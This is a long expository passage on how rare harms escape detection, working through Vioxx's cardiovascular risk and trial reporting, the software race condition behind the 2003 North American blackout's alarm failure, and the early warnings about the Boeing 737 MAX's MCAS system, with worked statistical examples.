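Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor has 50 patients on a drug like Vioxx, and that 1% of them would have a heart attack in any year without it. The doctor would expect 0.5 heart attacks a year without the drug, and 0.7 if the drug raises the risk by 40%. The difference is one extra heart attack every five years on average, in patients who are old enough for heart attacks to be unsurprising.

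Keeping careful notes would hardly help the doctor detect the harm. Over ten years, the doctor would expect five heart attacks if the drug were harmless and seven if it were harmful. But about a quarter of doctors would see seven or more by chance even if the drug were harmless, and about 30% would see five or fewer even if it were harmful.

One can calculate how many patients it would take to see the difference reliably. Let $r_0$ be the yearly rate without the drug and $r_1$ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly

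$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(r_0+r_1)}{(r_1-r_0)^2}$$

patient-years in each group, where a patient-year is one patient observed for one year. With $r_0 = 0.01$ and $r_1 = 0.014$, this comes to about 12,000 patients taking the drug for a year and another 12,000 similar people not taking it. Some 240 doctors would have to combine their records on each side.

A doctor treating patients on Vioxx would notice nearly every heart attack among them but could not trace any to the drug, so even with good medical care the chance of detecting the hazard would be close to zero. Finding the excess heart attacks required data on many thousands of patients and a comparison group, and in 1999 mainly Merck and the FDA had such data.

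### VIGOR: 20 heart attacks against 4

Merck wanted to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, so it ran a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). In the first half of 1999, researchers at 301 centers in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. They randomly assigned 4,047 to rofecoxib and 4,029 to naproxen. The daily dose of rofecoxib was 50 milligrams, twice the maximum the FDA had approved for long-term use. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug, and the median follow-up was nine months.

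The trial met its goal. Bombardier and colleagues reported that rofecoxib and naproxen relieved arthritis equally well, and that the rofecoxib group had about half the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar events. The most serious of these occurred in 16 patients on rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen.

Heart attacks, however, were more common on rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a statement by three editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which had published the trial, gives the complete figures as 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Both groups had about 2,700 patient-years of exposure, so the relative risk, meaning the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, was 5. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 1.68 to 20.13. It is wide because there were only 24 heart attacks, but it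 excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

Rofecoxib patients had 21 fewer serious stomach events and 16 more heart attacks than naproxen patients. The rate of death from cardiovascular causes was 0.2% in both groups.

The published article made the heart attack risk with rofecoxib hard to see. It gave the heart attacks as percentages (0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen) without the counts, and it described the result as a lower incidence with naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. The same figures mean that the risk with rofecoxib was four or five times the risk with naproxen. The two descriptions are arithmetically equivalent, but the first suggests that naproxen prevented heart attacks and the second suggests that rofecoxib caused them.

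### The explanation that naproxen protected the heart

The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. There was a biological reason to think naproxen was protective. COX-1 makes thromboxane, which causes platelets to clump into clots. Naproxen interferes with clotting by blocking COX-1, much as aspirin does, while rofecoxib does not block it. Before the results came in, the VIGOR researchers had expected that patients on an older NSAID might have fewer clots, and they had arranged for independent committees to assess cardiovascular events for a later pooled analysis. This counts in the explanation's favor, because it was not invented afterwards to defend the drug.

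The best evidence that naproxen protected the heart came from comparisons without naproxen. Konstam, Weir and colleagues (2001), in *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib*, pooled 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients and compared the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, nonfatal heart attacks and nonfatal strokes. The rate was slightly lower on rofecoxib than on placebo or on NSAIDs other than naproxen, and higher only in comparison with naproxen. If rofecoxib damaged the heart, the damage should also have appeared in the comparison with placebo.

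Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, 2004) looked at heart attacks alone in 18 trials and found a somewhat similar pattern. Walling (*Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*, 2005) tabulates their figures by comparison group.

| Rofecoxib compared with | Konstam and colleagues: deaths, heart attacks and strokes | Jüni and colleagues: heart attacks only |
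|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.38) | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |
| NSAIDs other than naproxen | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.55) | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| Naproxen | 1.69 (1.07 to 2.69) | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |

This evidence is weak because the confidence intervals are wide. Konstam and colleagues could not rule out a 38% increase in risk compared with placebo, and the trials analyzed by Jüni and colleagues were consistent with a tripling. The trials had also enrolled few people with heart disease. The median rate across the control groups examined by Jüni and colleagues was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. At that rate, by the formula above, reliably detecting a 40% increase in heart attacks would take about 80,000 patient-years in each group. The 23 trials in the 2001 analysis had a little more than 14,000 in total.

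The naproxen explanation also required naproxen to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. If rofecoxib had no effect, the naproxen group would have had about 20 heart attacks without naproxen, rather than the 4 it had. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies, which compare people who happen to take a drug with people who do not, and estimated that naproxen reduced heart attacks by 14%. That would have left about 17 in the naproxen group. Even the most favorable end of their range, a 25% reduction, would have left 15. They also found larger protective effects in the studies funded by Merck than in the others.

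A rival explanation was that rofecoxib itself promoted clotting. The body relies mainly on COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which keeps platelets from clumping and widens blood vessels. By blocking COX-2, rofecoxib could reduce this protection while leaving thromboxane, which promotes clotting, untouched. Researchers had known since the mid-1990s that rofecoxib reduced prostacyclin. Both explanations therefore had biological support, but the VIGOR article discussed only the one more favorable to Merck's drug.

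### Three heart attacks missing from the published article

The published percentages reflected 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib, but there had been 20. The editors learned of the other three in 2001, when the FDA published updated figures, but assumed that the authors had heard about them too late to include them. In November 2005, a Merck memo of 5 July 2000 emerged in a lawsuit. Curfman and colleagues concluded from it that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

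The editors recalculated the results with and without the missing cases. The article had divided patients by whether earlier heart trouble or stroke meant they should have been taking low-dose aspirin.

| Patients | Heart attacks without the three cases | With the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 on rofecoxib, 4 on naproxen | 20 on rofecoxib, 4 on naproxen |
| Should have been taking aspirin | 8 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
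| All others | 9 and 4 | 12 and 4 |

Including the three missing cases raised the overall relative risk only from 4.25 to 5. They mattered more among the 96% of patients who did not need aspirin and most resembled ordinary users. The article reported no significant difference between the drugs in this group, which made the problem look confined to a few people who should have been on aspirin anyway. The three cases raised the group's relative risk from 2.25 to 3. The confidence interval still just included 1 (0.91 to 12.78), so the difference would not have become significant, but the article's statement would have been much less reassuring. The editors also reported that other cardiovascular data had been deleted from the manuscript two days before its submission in May 2000, and they said the omissions called the integrity of the heart data into question.

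The researchers disputed this. Thomas Schnitzer, one of those not employed by Merck, made their case in an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's safety board had set a date after which cardiovascular events would no longer count, and the three heart attacks happened after that date but before the slightly later cutoff for stomach events. He argued that changing such rules afterwards breaks a basic principle of clinical research. He also said that the researchers outside Merck learned of the extra cases only six months after publication, that the deleted table was empty, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. He asked why the journal had waited, since the numbers had been public since February 2001. Schnitzer was by then working with a company that had recently made a deal with Merck.

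His point about fixed cutoffs is sound, but it explains only why the main analysis left out the three cases, not why the article didn't mention them at all. A sentence or a footnote would have broken no rule. The editors replied that a paper on a drug's safety must report all relevant risks, and that the article should have given the heart results about as much space as the stomach results.

NEJM was not vigilant either. According to the timeline in CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, Merck gave the FDA data that included the three cases in August 2000, and the FDA posted a review with the full count of 20 on 8 February 2001. James Wright, who had drawn attention to the cases in print in 2002 and was an expert witness for law firms suing Merck, told CMAJ that NEJM should have reacted when the FDA published the figures. For almost five years, the full count of heart attacks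 was available in the FDA's files, but a doctor who read only NEJM would not have known that its number was wrong.

According to the drug-safety history, the FDA responded to VIGOR by requiring Merck to add cardiovascular precautions to the label, but it did not ask for further clinical safety trials, though scientists had called for them.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

A Merck trial set up for another purpose finally produced a clear comparison with placebo. APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), which enrolled its first patients in February 2000, tested whether rofecoxib would stop polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from returning in the large bowel. According to *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005), 1,287 people took 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, the highest recommended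 long-term dose, and 1,299 took a placebo. Treatment was to last three years. Committees that did not know which treatment each patient was taking reviewed every possible cardiovascular event.

In the rofecoxib group, 46 patients had a confirmed event involving a blood clot, such as a heart attack or a stroke, over 3,059 patient-years, compared with 26 patients over 3,327 patient-years in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten patients died in each group. The trial's safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and on 30 September 2004 Merck ended it and withdrew Vioxx worldwide.

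Because the trial did not use naproxen, nobody could attribute the excess risk to a comparison drug that protected the heart. Merck said instead that the excess risk appeared only after 18 months of use. In the first 18 months, the rofecoxib group had 22 events and the placebo group had 20. Afterwards, they had 24 and 6. But the early figures were compatible with anything from a 36% lower risk to more than double the risk. In a correction summarized in NEJM (2006), the journal acknowledged a misstatement about the statistical test behind the 18-month claim, and its consultant said that the data could not show a shorter course to be safe. Another trial, in which patients took rofecoxib for a median of only 7.4 months, also found more cardiovascular events.

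Some effects appeared much sooner. By about five months, more rofecoxib patients than placebo patients had heart failure or fluid in the lungs, and the final totals were 17 on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo.

### How a cumulative meta-analysis works

The withdrawal raised the question of whether Merck or the FDA could have found the risk earlier from trials they already had. Researchers can answer this by pooling the results of separate trials in a meta-analysis and repeating it for each date when new data arrived.

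1. They collect every trial that meets rules fixed in advance, including unpublished ones, and take the number of heart attacks in each group.
2. They calculate the relative risk within each trial separately. Patients on the drug are only ever compared with patients in the same trial, so differences in age or health between trials do not distort the result.
3. They average the results, giving more weight to trials with more events. In two groups of equal size with $a$ and $b$ events, where events are rare, the logarithm of the relative risk has a variance of about $1/a + 1/b$, and the trial's weight is one divided by this variance.
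4. They put the trials in the order in which their data became available and repeat the average after each one.
5. They look for the date at which the confidence interval first excludes 1.

Three invented trials, each with groups of equal size, show the effect.

| Trial | Heart attacks, drug and comparison | Relative risk in this trial | Pooled relative risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 and 4 | 1.50 (0.42 to 5.3) | 1.50 (0.42 to 5.3) |
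| Second | 9 and 5 | 1.80 (0.60 to 5.4) | 1.67 (0.73 to 3.8) |
| Third | 13 and 5 | 2.60 (0.93 to 7.3) | 1.98 (1.04 to 3.8) |

A researcher who read the three reports separately would find three results that chance could explain. The pooled analysis reaches conventional significance when the third trial arrives. (The calculation here is the simplest version. The researchers who studied rofecoxib also allowed for real differences between trials, although they found very little sign of any.)

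Testing the data after every new trial increases the chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% threshold, a drug with no effect would appear to do harm or good about 14% of the time. A company or regulator that watches accumulating data continuously has to use a stricter threshold or accept more false alarms.

### Could anybody have known in 2000?

Jüni and colleagues applied this method to trials of rofecoxib in people with arthritis or back pain. They dated each trial by when its safety data first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal, so that each year's result used only information available at the time. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk of heart attack on rofecoxib was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). Trials over the next year brought the total to 64 heart attacks and left the estimate almost unchanged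 at 2.24. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

The case is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because VIGOR contributed 24 of the 52 heart attacks in the pool by the end of 2000, all of them from a comparison with naproxen. Before VIGOR, the pool held 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and showed no sign of a difference. Anyone who believed in 2000 that naproxen protected the heart could have objected to pooling VIGOR with the placebo trials. Jüni and colleagues tested whether the relative risk depended on the comparison drug and found no good evidence that it did (p = 0.41, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences of this size). With so few events, however, the test could easily have missed a real difference. They estimated a relative risk of 1.04 against placebo alone. Their strongest argument against the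 naproxen explanation came from 11 observational studies, only one of which had appeared by the end of 2000.

A 2009 analysis of placebo-controlled trials avoids the dispute about naproxen. Researchers pooled patient-level data from all 30 such trials that Merck had conducted before September 2004, with 20,152 patients, and counted deaths from any cause together with cardiovascular events involving clots.

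| Data available by | Relative risk against placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The 2.18 for December 2000 was not statistically significant and fell to 1.35 within six months, so it does little to confirm the 2.30 from Jüni and colleagues. An analyst in December 2000 would have had good reason to worry but only a poor idea of the size of the risk. The result was on the border of significance by June 2001 and significant by April 2002, almost two and a half years before the withdrawal. No individual doctor could have detected a 40% increase, which is about the size in the worked example above.

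Merck's own pooled analysis in 2001 had found a relative risk of 0.84 against placebo. Its confidence interval reached 1.38 and so included the 1.35 that later researchers calculated for June 2001, which means the two results conflict less than they seem to. The two analyses also used different sets of trials and counted different events. The mistake in 2001 was to treat an estimate with such a wide interval as evidence that there was no excess risk.

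The results also depended on how trials counted heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 3.88 in trials where an outside committee reviewed the diagnoses and 0.79 in the others. They suspected that trials without outside review had misclassified some heart attacks. If so, detection was imperfect even in controlled trials, where researchers were looking for side effects.

When the analysis by Jüni and colleagues came out, Merck told Swissinfo (*Vioxx dangers were evident four years ago*) that it had been "vigilant in monitoring and disclosing the cardiovascular safety of Vioxx", and disagreed that it should have withdrawn the drug years before. It had told the FDA about the extra VIGOR cases in 2000 and had arranged outside review of cardiovascular events from 1998. Matthias Egger, one of the Swiss team, replied that Merck and the regulators could have done the same analysis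 at the time. His team had to use the US freedom of information law to get some of the data. Swissinfo also reported claims in the *Wall Street Journal* that internal emails showed the company knew of the risk in 2000.

Both analyses rely partly on hindsight, because the researchers chose which events to count and which trials to include after the answer was known. But most of the method already existed in 2000, and the VIGOR researchers had planned to pool cardiovascular events before they saw any results. The evidence at the end of 2000 justified a trial designed to measure heart risk, though not immediate withdrawal. Patients on rofecoxib had clearly had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, naproxen would have needed an implausibly large protective effect to explain the difference, and nobody had evidence good enough to clear rofecoxib. Judging by APPROVe, a trial that followed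 about 2,600 people for three years could have settled the question. The case for withdrawal based on comparisons with placebo became strong between mid-2001 and April 2002, for anyone with access to all the trials.

The data behind Vioxx's approval did not appear in peer-reviewed journals until about a year and a half after the drug went on sale, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drug.

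### An estimate of the harm

The number of extra cases a drug causes is roughly the total time people spend taking it, multiplied by the background rate and the proportional increase in risk. With the invented numbers from earlier, ten million patient-years at a 1% background rate and a 40% increase would mean 40,000 extra heart attacks.

Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated the real figure for the United States using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organization in California. They studied patients aged 18 to 84 who had taken an NSAID between 1999 and 2001, and compared the drug use of everyone in this group who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with that of similar patients who had not. *Graham Vioxx study*, in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, puts the group at 1.4 million people and the increase in risk with Vioxx at 34% compared with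 users of other NSAIDs. Naproxen users had a 14% higher risk than the comparison group, whereas Merck's explanation of VIGOR required naproxen to lower the risk.

*Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reported an estimate that rofecoxib could have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the US after its launch. That is an average of about 16,000 to 26,000 cases a year over the five years and four months the drug was sold.

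The range probably understates the uncertainty. Doctors had chosen who received Vioxx, so users may have differed from other patients in ways that the records did not capture. Extending the result to the whole country also assumes that Californians in one health plan resemble other American users in their doses and heart health. The researchers acknowledged that they had too few cases to answer all their questions. The total also depends heavily on the background rate of heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues calculated that Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 people like those in Tennessee's Medicaid program for low-income patients, where more than 40% of Vioxx users had a history of cardiovascular disease. Those figures assume a relative risk of 2.24. If Vioxx instead raised the risk by 40%, the Tennessee figure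 would be one in about 215. The exact total is therefore doubtful, but even a much smaller one would amount to thousands of heart attacks a year.

### What the FDA could do afterwards

In 1999 the FDA relied largely on reports that companies, doctors and patients sent in when they suspected a drug had caused harm. This system works for rare and unusual injuries, because a doctor who sees one wonders about its cause, but it could do little to detect an increase in something as common as heart attacks.

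According to BTW Media, reforms after Vioxx gave the FDA more authority over studies and safety labeling of drugs already on sale, and expanded trial registration and the disclosure of results. They also expanded active surveillance, in which a regulator searches large collections of medical records for differences in rates instead of waiting for reports. Congress put most of these powers into law in 2007. BTW Media cautions that the reforms came out of a wider debate about drug safety, not from Vioxx alone.

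Active surveillance addresses the problem in the worked example because a database of a million patients can supply the 12,000 patient-years needed in each group, which no doctor could collect. Someone still has to ask about the right drug and the right harm. The Kaiser Permanente records that Graham and colleagues used ran only to the end of 2001, and their full analysis appeared in January 2005, four months after Merck withdrew the drug.

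## The 2003 North American blackout: a software fault that years of service had not triggered

The alarm software that contributed to the 2003 blackout, part of General Electric's XA/21 control-room system, contained a fault that could stop every alarm in a power company's control room. As far as anyone knows, the fault had never appeared before 14 August 2003, because the conditions that triggered it had never occurred together. Pooling the trials of Vioxx could have exposed its danger at least two years before Merck withdrew it, but the alarm software apparently had no earlier failures to pool.

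On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which the two governments commissioned. It gives cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone.

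### What the XA/21 did for FirstEnergy

The Ohio utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its operators relied on the XA/21, an energy management system that the company had used since 1995. The system collected readings from the grid, displayed them on screens and let the operators control equipment remotely. Its alarm program sounded a signal and marked the screen whenever a switch changed position or a voltage or power flow passed a limit. FirstEnergy's control room did not have the large wall map that many others use to show which lines are out.

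Engineers can set up an alarm system to warn operators when it stops working, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning. A control room with failed alarms therefore seemed the same as one with a healthy grid. Operators who conclude from a lack of alarms that the grid is fine are reasoning from a clean record, though one of minutes rather than years. Once the alarm program stopped, it could not detect any problem, so the lack of alarms was not evidence that the grid was fine.

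### The afternoon of 14 August

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled, and new events piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system automatically moved everything, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who worked on the problem without telling the operators. At 15:08 they restarted the main server. Their checks showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the operators whether they were back.

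Meanwhile, the grid was losing transmission lines. At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line, one of the main routes for power into Cleveland, touched a tree, and its protective equipment switched it off. It was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines, which grew hotter and sagged. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41.

FirstEnergy's operators had several chances to notice that something was wrong. American Electric Power, a neighboring utility that shared the third line, phoned at 14:32 to say that the line had briefly tripped five minutes earlier, which FirstEnergy's operators had not seen. When it phoned again at 15:19, a FirstEnergy operator answered that he had no alarm and saw no problem. American Electric Power then dismissed its own correct readings as a "fluke", even though a technician had confirmed the trip on site. At about 15:35 a nuclear plant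 reported voltage spikes. One FirstEnergy operator said "I'm not showing anything" and supposed that the trouble was on somebody else's system.

At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. They discussed restarting the whole XA/21 system, but the operators thought the grid was too precarious to go without it. (A complete restart early the next morning did clear the fault.) Lower-voltage lines were already failing too, and 16 eventually did. At 16:05:57 the last big line from the south tripped, though it had not touched anything. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, had responded to the heavy current and low voltage as if they were one. After that no operator could have stopped the cascade. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

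### Two processes writing to the same data

GE needed about eight weeks to find the fault. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, described it as a race condition, the same broad type of error that caused the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler. Two processes in the XA/21 shared a data structure that only one should have been able to change at a time, but a coding error in one of them let both write to it at once. This corrupted the data, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

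A simplified example, which is not GE's actual code, shows how this can happen. Suppose a program stores alarms in numbered slots and links the slots in a chain by having each one hold the number of the next.

1. Process A looks up the next free slot and finds that it is 8. Before A can mark the slot as taken, process B looks it up and also gets 8.
2. A puts its alarm in slot 8, links slot 7 to it and records slot 8 as the end of the chain.
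3. B puts its own alarm in slot 8, overwriting A's. It then links the end of the chain to its new alarm. The end of the chain is now slot 8, so slot 8 is linked to itself.
4. The program that reads the chain reaches slot 8, follows the link to slot 8, and continues like this forever.

If B had arrived a moment later, it would have received slot 9 and nothing would have gone wrong. On the XA/21, the error could occur only within a window of milliseconds. The window in Tyler had been about eight seconds, so a physicist could reproduce the error by practicing until he typed fast enough.

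About half a dozen GE employees searched for the fault with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. The alarm routine alone had roughly a million lines of code. The team eventually reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory by adding delays to the code and feeding the program alarms. The delays made the two processes much more likely to collide.

GE then sent a patch to every XA/21 customer, more than 100 utilities worldwide. FirstEnergy installed GE's fixes and sped up its plans to replace the system, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*.

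### Three million hours without the fault

Unum told The Register that GE had "in excess of three million online operational hours" in which nothing had set off the bug. The figure is GE's own, given in defense of its testing, but it is plausible. Three million hours spread over 100 installations is about three and a half years each, and FirstEnergy's system alone had been running for eight years. FirstEnergy's spokesman also said that the fault "had never evidenced itself until that day" (OODA Loop, 2004). Both companies had reason to describe the bug as impossible to foresee, though their interests differed over who was to blame.

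By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one failure per million hours. Even at that rate, one utility's system running all year, or 8,760 hours, would fail about once in 114 years. But 100 installations would run 876,000 hours a year and have nearly one failure a year between them. The chance of at least one in any given year would be about 58%.

The upper bound is a pessimistic reading of the record. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the formula $t_0/(t_0+t)$ gives a 77% chance that 100 installations would run for the next year, a combined 876,000 hours, without a failure. That leaves a 23% chance of losing the alarms in at least one control room. A buyer could reasonably have accepted the risk for one control room, but GE should have expected from the same record that the alarms would eventually fail somewhere.

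These calculations assume that somebody would have recognized an earlier failure, but the record on this is less clear than GE's statement suggests. FirstEnergy's staff told the task force that the alarm program had failed before, and one operator said such failures were not unusual. The company maintained that this failure behaved differently from all the earlier ones. That is believable, because restarting a single server did not fix it and complete restarts were rare enough for staff to remember. The evidence about the other utilities is weaker. If only one in ten occurrences would have been reported to GE, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to ten per million hours, or nearly nine failures a year across 100 installations.

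After the earlier alarm failures, whatever their cause, FirstEnergy could have installed a warning to alert operators when the alarms stopped working. It would have worked on 14 August too, even if nobody knew that the race condition existed.

A second assumption is that every hour of service counts equally. The chance of triggering a race condition depends on how often the processes use the shared data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a quiet hour two processes each write to it once, at a random moment, and that they collide if the second starts within a millisecond after the first. The chance of a collision is 0.001 seconds out of 3,600, or one in 3.6 million. In a busy hour with 100 writes each, 10,000 pairs of writes could collide, so we would expect about one collision every 360 busy hours. A long record made up mostly of quiet hours would therefore give little assurance about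 the busy ones, when operators most need alarms. The Register attributed the failure to an unusual combination of events and alarm conditions on the equipment that FirstEnergy was monitoring, which fits this pattern, although a single occurrence cannot confirm it.

Unum doubted that more testing would have found the bug, and he was probably right about ordinary testing. If the fault appeared once in three million hours, testers would have needed nine million hours, or about a thousand years on one machine, for a 95% chance of seeing it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, told The Register that the underlying problem was makers of critical systems ignoring a large body of research on building robust software. GE's search partly supports Neumann. Its engineers found the bug by changing the program's timing, and they could have done that before the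 blackout, though they would not have had a known crash to reproduce.

### How much of the blackout was due to the fault

GE objected to news reports that blamed its software. GE Energy (2004) said in a statement that the operators still had access to accurate information. The rest of the XA/21 did generally go on collecting valid readings and sending them to neighboring utilities. But the operators would have had to search through many screens by hand, at times waiting up to 59 seconds for a screen that normally refreshed in one to three, and they did not know they needed to.

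The software fault did not bring down any lines. The task force found four groups of causes: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system's weaknesses, its operators' poor awareness of what was happening, its failure to control tree growth, and inadequate help from the regional bodies that oversee the grid. The alarm failure belongs to the second group, but much of the criticism in that group concerned FirstEnergy's practices, such as having no procedure for checking that its monitoring tools worked after a repair.

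Another safeguard failed independently. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's part of the grid, used a computer model to spot dangerous conditions. An engineer switched off the model's automatic updates to correct an error, then went to lunch without switching them back on. The model also lacked data about a failed line, and it did not successfully analyze the grid without that line until 15:41, when FirstEnergy was losing its third main line.

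The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. Working alarms would probably have given the operators a real chance to do this, because the first line failed an hour before that time, but it is much less certain that they would have done it. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand, and its operators had no simulator training or formal preparation for emergencies. They did not cut any demand in the 23 minutes after they learned that the alarms were dead.

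The trees also had a clean record. Investigators found no sustained outage known to have been caused by trees on the three lines in 2001, 2002 or 2003 before that day. Unlike the software fault, this hazard was visible. Observers on FirstEnergy's inspection flights in 2001 and 2002 had noted many trees that needed trimming along its lines, and the company's five-year trimming cycle was normal for the industry. A crew clearing trees under the second line saw it fail three spans away.

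## Boeing 737 MAX: the warnings before each crash, 2017–2019

The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal crash. Lion Air flight 610 then fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

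People had more warning about the 737 MAX's MCAS software than about the alarm fault behind the 2003 blackout. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot failed to recover from an MCAS fault in a simulator. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air crew struggled with the software and survived. After that crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculated that more crashes would follow.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and harshly criticized Boeing and the FAA. Its documents and dates are better evidence than its judgments about motives.

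### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and they tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

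The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, explained the software to the US Senate. As Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, described it, MCAS worked like this:

1. It ran only when a pilot was flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for takeoff and landing) fully retracted.
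2. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. One movement could last about 10 seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. These adjust the aircraft's trim, meaning its balance between nose-up and nose-down.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

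With an accurate sensor, the cycle ended when the nose came down and the reading fell, but a sensor stuck at a high reading could keep it going indefinitely. Each movement of the stabilizer was a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. The FAA (2020) found that several movements together could tilt the aircraft so far that pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

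### Why pilots had not been told

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In March 2016 it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. In January 2017 the FAA also approved removing it from its own report on pilot training for the MAX. Boeing said it did not want to burden pilots with unnecessary information. It had told the FAA's training officials that MCAS worked by itself and operated "way" outside normal flying.

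That description was fair as long as the sensor worked. But a bad sensor could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb after takeoff, when the pilots were busy and close to the ground. During development, Boeing had also extended the software to lower speeds and, in 2016, given it more control over the stabilizer.

### The record that reassured

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate, which the FAA issued on 8 March 2017. The FAA said such certificates let manufacturers "build on successful and safe prior designs" in written answers printed in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a December 2019 hearing. AECL had similarly carried its confidence over from an earlier machine to the Therac-25. Earlier 737s had no MCAS, so their operating record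 contained no evidence about it.

US commercial airlines as a whole also had an excellent safety record. The FAA's testimony to Congress, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), reported one passenger death in ten years and more than 90 million flights.

The MAX entered service with the Malaysian airline Malindo Air in May 2017 and flew for 17 months before its first crash. By a rough calculation, that record was too short to show that the MAX was as safe as the previous 737 model. Airlines had about 240 of the aircraft by the first crash. If the fleet grew steadily from zero, it averaged about 120 aircraft over the 17 months and, at an assumed five flights a day each, made about 310,000 flights. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate after that many flights without a crash was about 10 per million flights. The previous model had one fatal crash per 10 million flights,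 according to Boeing data in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The MAX's clean record was therefore compatible with a crash rate about 100 times that of its predecessor.

### What people inside Boeing knew

In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot called the result "catastrophic", and on a real flight it could have meant losing the aircraft. FAA guidance, which Boeing followed in its safety assessment, assumed that pilots would recognize such a problem and react in four seconds.

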